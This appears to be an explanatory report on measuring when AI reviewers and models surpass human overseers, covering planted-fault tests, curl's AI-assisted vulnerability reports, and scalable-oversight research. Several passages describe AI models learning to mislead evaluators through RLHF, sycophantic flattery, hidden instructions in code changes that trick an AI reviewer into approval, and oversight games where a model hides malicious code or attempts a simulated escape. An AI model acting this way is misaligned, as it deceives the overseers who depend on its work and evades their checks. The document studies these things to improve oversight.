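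Planted errors can also be too easy. In 2025, teams in a contest called AIxCC used AI tools to search for security flaws that the organizers had planted in well-known programs, including curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg, who founded curl, later found that three of the flaws planted in it were nearly identical crude errors in support for invented protocols, one of them named "totallyfineprotocl". Anyone who knew curl would have wondered why that code was there. Stenberg thought many modern tools could find these flaws, and he had heard of a plan to put back real vulnerabilities that curl had fixed.

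Real past faults are more natural, but the AI or long-serving staff may already know them. The best source is probably faults from the team's own private code that the reviewers being tested have never seen. The team can then ask a colleague to guess which changes somebody has altered. McAleese and colleagues did something similar by training models to recognize altered code, and found that small models struggled.

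Reviewers may also behave differently if they know that an AI wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, used Python files that people had written before October 2021, with faults added for the study. Some participants saw certain passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same passages without the label. A team that only wants to compare reviewers can hide the author's identity from all of them.

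Suppose the team plants one fault in each of 100 changes. The person finds 45 and the AI finds 60, including 35 that both find. The AI alone finds 25 and the person alone finds 10, so McNemar's statistic is (25 − 10)² / 35 = 6.4, above the threshold of 3.84. The team should also include unaltered changes, because reviewers who know that every change contains a fault will keep looking until they find one. Someone has to check any faults they report in the unaltered changes, since some will be real.

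These results apply only to faults like the planted ones. OpenAI's programs were short and self-contained, while a serious bug in a large product may come from several files that each look correct. Trębacz and colleagues found that an AI reviewer caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole codebase and run the code. A test that shows only the changed lines will therefore underestimate a current AI reviewer, and probably an experienced human too.

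### Estimating how many faults both have missed

A team can also learn something from ordinary code without planting anything. Suppose a person finds 20 real faults in it, the AI finds 40, and ten are on both lists. The person found ten of the AI's 40, or 25%. If the AI's 40 are typical of all the faults in the code, the person found about 25% of those too, so the person's 20 are a quarter of the total:

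estimated total = person's faults × AI's faults / faults found by both = 20 × 40 / 10 = 80

The AI's recall is then 40 out of 80, or 50%. Together they have found 50 faults, which leaves about 30 that neither has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

The team can see which of the two finds more by comparing their confirmed faults, 40 against 20, without knowing the total. The estimate of the total helps the team decide what to do next. If an AI finds twice as many faults as the person but misses half of all the faults, there are still many for someone else to find.

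The true total is usually larger than the estimate because people and AI miss some of the same faults. Suppose the code contains another 40 faults that appear only when customers use the program in ways that nobody wrote down. Neither the person nor the AI can find them, so their lists and the estimate of 80 stay the same. But the true total is 120, and recall is 17% for the person and 33% for the AI. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever some faults are easier than others for both to find, since the easy ones end up on both lists.

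The estimate can also be too high. If the person mostly finds design mistakes and the AI mostly finds memory errors, their findings will overlap little even if together they have found nearly every fault. The total in the example could be as low as 50, the number of faults they have already found.

*Following Dragons* (2026) provides a real overlap count. The researchers used code review comments to guide fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. People and a language model each turned the comments into instructions for the fuzzing tool. The model's instructions led to 24 bugs, 15 of which the human instructions had already led to. By the overlap method, the human instructions had a recall of about 63%. But the model worked only on 37 functions that one of the researchers had picked, so this figure doesn't measure recall for bugs elsewhere in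 the code.

Shared blind spots are a particular worry when an AI reviews its own code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents are making human inspection obsolete, but concedes that a model may miss the kind of vulnerability it tends to produce. The paper suggests having several agents, perhaps based on different models, agree before a change goes in. Their agreement would be less reassuring if they had all learned from similar code. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer consistently caught a larger share of known faults in human-written code than in code by the same underlying model. A shared blind spot could explain the difference, or the AI's mistakes could just be harder to find.

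Small errors in the lists can also change the estimate a lot. If ten of the AI's 40 reports are false alarms, the estimate drops from 80 to 60. If the person and the AI describe the same two faults in different words and nobody notices, the overlap falls from ten to eight and the estimate rises to 100. Chance can also change the overlap. An overlap of seven would give an estimate of 114, and 13 would give 62. The method works best when the lists are long and whoever confirms and matches the faults doesn't know who reported them.

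### What one side finds after the other has finished

The third method is closest to ordinary work. One side reviews a change and fixes the faults it finds, and then the other looks for any that remain. The order has to vary, because if the AI always goes second, as in Anthropic's test on past incidents, we learn which faults people missed but not which ones they would have found after the AI.

A team can have the person review first on a random half of its changes and the AI review first on the other half. Suppose the person finds 20 real faults in the first half and the AI then finds another 30. In the second half, the AI finds 40 and the person then finds another 10. The team would miss those 10 faults if it stopped human review, and how many it would miss is usually what it most wants to know.

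Even if the person finds no leftover faults in 100 changes, the true rate could still be about three in 100. The person may also have looked less carefully because the AI had already approved the code, which would be a form of automation bias. Planting a few errors after the AI has finished would show whether the person is still looking.

OpenAI tried a one-way version of this on its own training data. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that one human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. A second person rating "flawless" answers without CriticGPT gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

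The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that CriticGPT is four times as good as a second human rater. The 24% appears to be a share of only the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% is a share of all the answers. If CriticGPT reported a problem in a quarter of the answers, it would have exposed faults in 6% of the total, the same as a second person.

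A reviewer can also find a fault and fail to fix it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which tested AI models on one another's programs, judged each review by whether the final program was more correct than the first draft. Like an override audit, it counted the programs the reviewer fixed separately from those it broke.

### Why counts of comments are not counts of bugs

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish figures that look like answers to these questions. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that 54% of its code changes received substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced its AI reviewer, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

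OpenAI's 52.7% is closer to precision than to recall, since it doesn't measure how many bugs the AI missed. It only approximates precision, because a programmer may change correct code to satisfy the reviewer, or may ignore a real bug when it seems unimportant or the deadline is close.

Anthropic's figures show that many more changes now receive comments. Its AI reviewer found issues in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues each. But a comment can describe a serious bug or a minor one. If 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, at least 440 of the 540 with comments received them for something else. The rise also doesn't show how good Anthropic's human reviewers were. The company says code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and many changes were getting only a quick look, so the earlier 16% may partly reflect a lack of time.

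The figure of under 1% depends on engineers bothering to mark findings as wrong. Even if it is accurate, a finding can be correct and still not be worth anyone's time. Anthropic does describe one finding that was clearly worthwhile, which flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from logging people in. The engineer said they would have missed the problem.

Independent studies of public projects have found much lower rates. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions, significantly less than the share of human suggestions they adopted.

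These rates measure social pressure as well as the quality of the comments, because a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague who has to approve the change. On their own, they don't show that people are much better reviewers. The gap between 0.9% and 52.7% is also much too wide to give "AI code review" a single success rate.

Bugs that reach users would be better evidence. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer accepted changes at OpenAI now need a bug fix later. They give no number or comparison group, but a company could measure this by switching the AI reviewer on for a random half of its projects.

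### How curl and Linux came to trust AI reports

Outsiders also review open-source code for security flaws and report them to its maintainers. The maintainers check every report, so they can count confirmed vulnerabilities rather than just comments. Stenberg has published such counts for curl, which has about 176,000 lines of code and an estimated 30 billion installations.

Between 2019 and July 2025, curl paid over $90,000 for reports of 81 real vulnerabilities. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reports that about 20% of that year's submissions were obvious AI-generated junk and only about 5% had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. According to LWN, Stenberg started using a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. The project ended its payments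 on February 1, 2026.

The reports changed within weeks. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published that April, Stenberg wrote that junk was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and about 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, described the same change in early April. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said. Earlier AI reports hadn't worried him because they were so obviously wrong.

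The confirmed share could have tripled without better AI, the obvious explanation, because curl had also just removed the financial reason to send in bad reports. Suppose that 100 reports used to contain five real vulnerabilities. If ending the payments drove away 68 of the bad reports and none of the good ones, five of the remaining 32, or 15.6%, would be real.

If the end of payments had raised the confirmed share only by discouraging false reports, the total number of reports would have fallen by two-thirds. Instead it doubled. Twice as many reports with three times the confirmed share means about six times as many real vulnerabilities, found by people curl was no longer paying. Curl's decision to end payments can't explain that increase, or what happened at Linux, a separate project. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects said they had seen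 the same trend, though this was an informal poll and projects that had noticed nothing were less likely to reply.

AI tools had been finding real flaws in curl for months before the change. In August 2025 a Google team using an AI agent sent the first accurate AI-assisted vulnerability report that Stenberg knew of. The next month, a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent him a list of over 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath, and about 50 of them led to fixes. Other people were still sending in junk. Presumably Rogers and the Google team had better tools and could recognize a bad report before sending it.

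The bounty reports of 2025 were a poor guide to what AI could do, because many came from people who couldn't tell whether the AI was right. Better models probably explain most of what happened in spring 2026, partly because they let less skilled people produce good reports. The curl figures can't separate the effect of better models from the spread of better tools built around them.

In autumn 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that many users still believed curl was receiving mostly invented reports, and that some urged him to ignore anything made with AI. A project that had adopted such a rule in 2025 would have avoided a lot of wasted work at first, but by the following spring it would have been rejecting reports of real vulnerabilities.

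According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, as many as it had paid for from 2019 to mid-2025. These flaws had all got past curl's reviewers, so they are leftover faults on a large scale. But they show only what the reviewers missed. Reviewers also caught flaws before release, and nobody has counted how many of those the AI tools would have caught.

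### Evidence in favor of human reviewers

Stenberg thinks human reviews of proposed changes are still "much better" than AI ones. He writes that people catch different things and keep changes consistent with the program's design. He also says that when human reviewers can't find anything more in a complicated change, the bots often still find a problem or two, and more often than not these are worth fixing.

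These observations are compatible if people and bots find different faults. Stenberg has more experience of both than almost anyone, but he gives no counts, and he describes what bots find after people have reviewed the code, but not what people find after bots. His judgement could also be out of date, as any expert's could, if the tools have improved since he formed it. The curl project could check his judgement by recording what people and bots each find independently over a few hundred changes.

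Anthropic had given only selected organizations access to Mythos, one of the strongest models available in spring 2026, because of its skill at finding security flaws. In May, someone with access ran it on curl and sent Stenberg the report. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes how the curl team spent hours on five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and ended up with one of low severity. The table compares this with the first batch of reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for open-source projects, in November.

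| Scan of curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Real vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

OSS Scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real fault counts. Stenberg considers its reports high in quality but thinks they label too many things as vulnerabilities. One of the four reports that did not identify a real fault had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In both scans the AI found real faults but needed people to judge how serious they were. It isn't clear that people are much better at this, since Stenberg says human reporters also misjudge severity.

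He concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl. But he acknowledges that those tools were used first, so the easier bugs had already been fixed. To compare the tools fairly, he would have had to run them all on the same earlier version of the code.

The vulnerabilities found later are a better reason to doubt that scan. Curl confirmed dozens more over the rest of the year, and Mythos missed many of them unless most were in new code. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner found a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A clean report from an AI, like one from a person, may only mean that the reviewer missed something.

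FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, suggests that reviewers can still find plenty of faults in code that AI writes. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 experienced open-source developers set tasks from projects they maintain and wrote criteria for whether they would accept the result. They spent over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover things that the instructions don't mention, such as fixing the same bug where it occurs elsewhere. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

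The best score at launch in October was 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes can also lose points, so at least 49.1% of the model's changes must have passed all the blocking criteria. Up to about half still had a problem serious enough for a maintainer to refuse them.

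This benchmark tests writing code, not reviewing it, and has no human score for comparison, so it can't show when AI overtook humans at either. While preparing the benchmark, Cognition also found evidence that human reviewers miss faults. The reference solutions started from changes that the projects had already accepted, but closer checking by people and AI often exposed rare cases that the code handled wrongly. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the accepted change. Some differences may reflect stricter standards rather than faults, but in one case an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the accepted code.

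Human reviewers also notice problems that automated tests miss. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not respond to feedback. The study did not test whether an AI reviewer would have raised the same objections.

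Controlled experiments with human reviewers are rarer than company figures. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes one in which expert developers reviewed code with and without an AI-written review. The AI's review drew their attention to different parts of the code, and they found more minor problems but not a larger number of serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. Measuring the time was useful because developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. However, the experiment didn't compare people with the AI alone, so the AI's review could have identified more or fewer serious faults than the people did.

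Some faults also need a separate test. *The End of Code Review* points out that an attacker can hide instructions in a code change that manipulate an AI reviewer into approving it. Such attacks have no equivalent for human reviewers and no complete defense. An AI could therefore be better than people at finding every kind of ordinary bug and still be worse at stopping a deliberate attacker.

The rejected FrontierCode solutions could support a much better comparison than any of these. They contain serious problems that current AI introduced by accident in large codebases, and maintainers have already written down what counts as a failure. Researchers could mix these solutions with acceptable ones, give the same set to experienced programmers and to AI reviewers from several companies, and count the blocking problems each finds. The human reviewers would have to be people who hadn't written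 the criteria, and someone would need to check any faults reviewers report that the criteria don't cover.

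## Finding signals when the overseer cannot judge the output

The maintainers behind FrontierCode could write down what counts as a failure because they knew their own projects well. For some work, nobody knows enough to do that. An AI may propose a ten-year research plan, or a legal strategy for a kind of case that no court has decided. The overseer then has to approve or reject it before the outcome is known, with no machine-checked proof and no better expert to consult.

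Most of the earlier tests are much weaker here. An override audit can measure how often the overseer and the AI disagree, but not how often each was right, and a test on the same cases can only be scored against other people's opinions. Planted errors still work, but only for faults someone could invent. The team can still look for contradictions in the AI's answers. It can also test its overseers on similar work where someone knows the right answer, and assume the result carries over.

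### Approval can rise while accuracy doesn't

The easiest thing to measure is how often overseers approve of the AI's work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether rising approval means better work, using small models that are long out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard training method in which a "reward model" learns to imitate people's ratings, and the AI then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

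In one task, the AI chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, which is roughly how the students checked them.

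| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed; *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the first row. In the second row, student evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. They don't seem to have been careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

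Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The AI saw such short extracts that more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long text.

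Given the criticism, the experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading answers, but it still shows that evaluators approved more answers from a model that was no more accurate. The rerun strengthens the case against relying on approval, because the reward model's score rose during training both in the original setup, where accuracy fell slightly, and in the corrected one, where accuracy rose by 23 points. An overseer who saw only that score could not have told which run had made the model more accurate.

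Chandna and colleagues also accept that AI products have learned to please people at the expense of the truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. When a user told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", it called this "incredibly powerful".

### Contradictions can prove an error

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. An overseer could have discovered this without knowing any correct answers by swapping the two options and asking again, because a model that always chooses A would switch its answer on every question.

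In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this idea into a general method. The tester needs a rule that links the correct answers to several questions, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though the tester can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

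"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" looks for contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person. Swapping the two sides' pieces and colors gives an equivalent position, so the evaluation should stay the same. It also shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 400,000 positions from real games, swapping the sides changed its rating by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of cases. Across 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed it by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In one master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after the move was played. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold.

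A contradiction rate also sets an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions, each in two wordings that must have the same answer, and contradicts itself on 12. At least 12 of its 200 answers are wrong, so it is at most 94% accurate. If the overseer takes the same test and contradicts themselves on 30, they are at most 85% accurate. The AI could still be the less accurate of the two, because 94% is only its upper limit. A chess engine that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself, but it would be useless. Consistency checks can therefore show that an AI is less accurate than people think, but they can't show that it has overtaken its overseer.

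### Testing overseers where experts know the truth

The sandwiching experiment, in which people who could question a model outscored it by about 10 points, was a simplified version of a more ambitious design that Bowman and colleagues describe. In the full design, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, without help from experts or anything experts have written. For example, they might try to make a model give only sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Experts check the result only once the non-experts think they have succeeded. The researchers then improve the method and try again, until it works on the first attempt.

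Sandwiching measures whether an oversight method works for people who can't judge the output themselves, while somebody else still can. Using the method on an AI that is ahead of every expert requires assuming that the AI's mistakes are no harder to expose than the ones in the experiment, and sandwiching can't test that assumption.

A team can use the same idea to find out where its own overseers can no longer tell good work from bad. It shows an overseer pairs of outputs, having already established which output in each pair is better, and asks the overseer to pick the better one. An overseer who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

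Suppose a software team has kept faulty solutions from four successive versions of its AI. It pairs each with a correct solution to the same problem, using thorough tests that the reviewers don't see to tell which solutions are correct. An overseer and an AI reviewer each judge 200 pairs per version.

| Version that wrote the faulty solution | Overseer chose correctly | AI reviewer chose correctly |
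| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 93% | 90% |
| Second | 81% | 86% |
| Third | 66% | 81% |
| Fourth (current) | 52% | 74% |

The differences on the first two versions could be due to chance. On the third, the AI reviewer is clearly ahead, so it has overtaken the overseer at judging faults of that kind. The overseer is still useful there, because 66% is well above guessing. On the fourth version, the overseer may be guessing, since someone tossing a coin would score between 43% and 57% about 96% of the time.

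Adding overseers helps only while each of them has some skill. If five people are each right 66% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right 52% of the time, the majority is right only 54% of the time.

An overseer who can only guess at the quality of the current AI's checkable work probably can't rank its uncheckable work either. Doing well on the checkable work doesn't show that the overseer can judge the rest, which may be harder. The faulty outputs used to test overseers should also come from the AI the team uses now. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have looked much better at judging outputs if the researchers had tested them only on the untrained model's mistakes.

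Collecting such pairs takes expert time, but some are already available. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a group of datasets containing correct and flawed solutions to hard problems, in which specialists have confirmed what each error is. A team can use it to check whether a reviewer found the actual error or became suspicious for some other reason. AI models sometimes did better than the human experts, particularly on a set of medical questions. The datasets can include only errors that experts could recognize, so they too become less useful as an AI moves beyond what experts can follow.

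### Why earlier successes may not last

*Confirmation bias* argues that the 2022 sandwiching experiment succeeded partly because participants knew some answers the model didn't. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (an average of 4.5, against 5.6 for those who answered wrongly), and participants did best when they sent none. This suggests that many of them answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

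That strategy works well with a weak model. If a person knows 30% of the answers and relies on an AI that gets 70% of the rest right, they score 79% together. That is nine points more than the AI would score alone, assuming it is equally accurate on the questions the person can answer. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the person's knowledge adds only 0.6 points, and the person has no way to notice the remaining errors.

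The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, since people probably also send more messages when a question is hard. The pattern was also absent from the timed reading questions, where participants didn't have time to finish the story and so could rarely have known the answer beforehand. They still beat the model on those questions, so prior knowledge can't explain the whole result.

The researchers then ran their own experiments, choosing questions that participants would know little about. In the main one, 106 freelancers got 48 questions each on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers, knew these were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for what to look up.

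GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done at least as well by always agreeing with the model. Their research also made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Several participants said that finding nothing to contradict the AI was a reason to believe it.

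The research helped somewhat, because participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* describes a smaller experiment in which people who read arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, though not overall. The participants were not specialists, the methods were simple, and the models were old. Overseers who know the field might find contradictory evidence that a freelancer would miss.

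### How the skill gap affects oversight

An overseer can be weaker than the AI and still catch its mistakes, as team Ash's reviewer did. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker the overseer can be. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to see through or stop a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hides malicious behavior in a program and the Guard inspects the code. Each model got separate Elo ratings as Guard and Houdini. As in chess, the difference between the players' ratings predicts how often each wins.

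In their model, a player's ability at the game stays flat until the player is capable enough to play at all, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off once being smarter no longer helps. So how well oversight works depends on which role the game favors and how far apart the players are in general ability.

Suppose checking is easier than hiding, so a Guard starts 200 rating points ahead of an equally capable Houdini and wins 76% of the games. If Houdini's rating rises by 200 points while the Guard's stays the same, each wins half the games. After another 200 points, the Guard wins 24%. The AI therefore overtakes its overseer in general ability well before the overseer starts losing most games.

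In three of the games, extra general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. The hidden code game was the exception, but only because stronger models more often produced a malicious program that worked. Their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more capable in general. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. Even with the best number of steps, the chance was 9.4% in a simulated AI escape, 10.0% for hidden code and 13.5% in Mafia, a game about finding a secret killer. It was 51.7% in debate, where a judge hears two models argue opposite sides and would be right 50% of the time by choosing at random.

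No person took part in any of these games, and the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, so the percentages are not estimates for human overseers. The ranking used to measure general ability was based on chatbot users' votes, so it partly reflects their approval.

### Can people with AI assistance remain useful judges?

The optimistic position is that people and AI make different mistakes, so combining their judgments well should beat either alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found this when people and an AI checked facts in AI-written answers and the AI's confidence determined how their ratings were combined. Giving people an AI assistant made them more accurate still, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at deciding when to trust it if it displayed only search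 results and evidence.

Later studies of a wider range of tasks have been less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was right on 68.9% of questions, and a majority vote of lay people was right on 49.9%. Combining the two by confidence gave 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. In tests of spotting deception, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

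Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for people to improve on the AI's judgements than the earlier study did. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. The groups were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. A second AI model would have added less than the people did, because the two models' mistakes were more alike. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for AI, so their result doesn't mean that people's contribution has grown since the earlier study.

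None of their methods for choosing between the human and AI answers achieved much of that potential gain. Even the best method for each combination of task and settings did 0.3 points worse, on average, than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI assistance made the problem worse. Some participants saw three possible answers from the AI, and others saw the task broken into parts, most of which the AI had filled in. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on items the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% with the suggested answers and 22% with the divided task. The researchers did not treat this as a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

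The case for pessimism is partly arithmetic, because people can't correct more errors than the AI makes. In Shi and colleagues' data, only the people were right on 127 of every 1,000 items, and only the AI was right on 155. Suppose the AI improved to 98% accuracy, while people remained as likely as before to be right where it was wrong and wrong where it was right. Only the people would then be right on about seven items, and only the AI on 232. Those seven could still be worth finding if they included a dangerous plan, but an overseer who trusted their own judgement in every disagreement would introduce far more errors than they corrected.

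The number of useful corrections will shrink as AI improves, but people can remain useful if they keep catching a good share of the remaining errors and know when to defer. Current assistance seems to reduce the share they catch. Shi and colleagues propose showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, or having them answer before they see any advice. They want to test both methods on wrong answers that the AI is confident about. A system that sends people only the AI's uncertain answers would never show them those errors.

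## How often to retest, and what to change when the AI is ahead

A test result describes one version of an AI on one date. To notice a crossover that comes later, a team has to test again, and its schedule limits how soon it can notice. If the team tests every T months and takes r months to report the result, and the crossover is equally likely to come at any time between two tests, then

average lag = T/2 + r

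If overseers test once a year and the results take four months to report, they learn that the AI has overtaken them an average of 10 months after it happens, and at most 16 months after. Testing every three months and reporting the results within one month cuts the average to 2.5 months and the maximum to four.

Real lags will usually be longer, because the formula assumes that the first test after the crossover detects the AI's lead. When the AI is only slightly ahead, a small test will often miss this. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting the lead, the team will need one extra test on average, which adds 12 months to the lag with yearly testing and three months with quarterly testing.

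Frequent testing also produces more false results. If the overseer and the AI are equally good, each test has about a 2.5% chance of showing the AI significantly ahead, so a team that tests four times a year will see this result at least once in about 10% of years. The team should repeat the test on fresh cases before changing anything.

### Testing after each release

Besides testing on a regular schedule, a team should retest after each new release of the AI and after any large change to its instructions or tools. An AI's abilities can jump when its developer releases a new version. If a much better version arrives two weeks after a yearly test, a team that follows only the schedule won't test it for more than 11 months.

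A team needn't retest its overseers for every new version of the AI. Their skills usually change slowly, so the team can run the new version on cases the overseers have already answered and compare its scores with their saved ones. This may take only a day or two, although the team has to keep the cases out of the AI's training data and replace some of them regularly. An override audit takes longer because the overseers have to work with the new version's output.

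Retesting intervals that once seemed reasonable may now be too long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If a team tests every 12 months and takes four months to report, its average lag is 10 months, which at the new pace allows as much progress as 20 months did before. Testing every six months would reduce the average lag to seven months, equivalent to 14 at the old pace. To get back to the equivalent of 10, the team would also have to cut its reporting time to two months.

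The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

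A team's own records are a better guide to its schedule than a general estimate. If its AI is five points behind the overseers and has been gaining two points a quarter, the crossover is probably seven or eight months away, and a yearly test could easily miss it. If the AI is 30 points behind and barely improving, retesting is less urgent.

A developer that watches for a threshold may still be late to recognize that its AI has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI's effect on its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR published this opinion almost four months later. The threshold doesn't compare AI with human overseers, but a developer could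 be similarly late to recognize that an AI has overtaken its overseers.

### A rule for deciding when to act

Separate test scores don't show whether to keep the review, which depends on what the review adds:

value of review = cost of the errors it fixes − cost of the errors it introduces − cost of the reviewers' time

An override audit measures how many common errors reviewers fix and how many they introduce. Serious errors may be too rare to appear in an audit, so the team also needs to know which faults people still find after the AI has checked the work, and whether they catch planted ones.

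These measurements can conflict. The table gives a reasonable response to some common combinations.

| Separate test | Overrides of ordinary errors | Serious faults that only people catch | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI ahead | Help | Some | Keep the review |
| AI ahead | Harm | Some | Limit overrides to serious faults |
| AI ahead | Harm | None, even when planted | Reduce or remove the review |
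| Person ahead | Harm | Some | Have the person do more of the work and correct less |

The last row describes team Cedar, whose reviewer wrote better code than the AI but spoiled too much of the AI's code when correcting it.

Usually the team won't be certain that the review has stopped helping, so it has to weigh the cost of removing the review too early against the cost of keeping it too long. Removing it is the better choice if

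probability that the review no longer helps > cost of acting too early / (cost of acting too early + cost of acting too late)

If acting too early would do 19 times as much harm as acting too late, the team should be at least 95% sure that the AI is ahead before acting. If the two harms are equal, 50% is enough. The usual threshold for statistical significance doesn't account for these harms, so a team can't use it to decide when to act.

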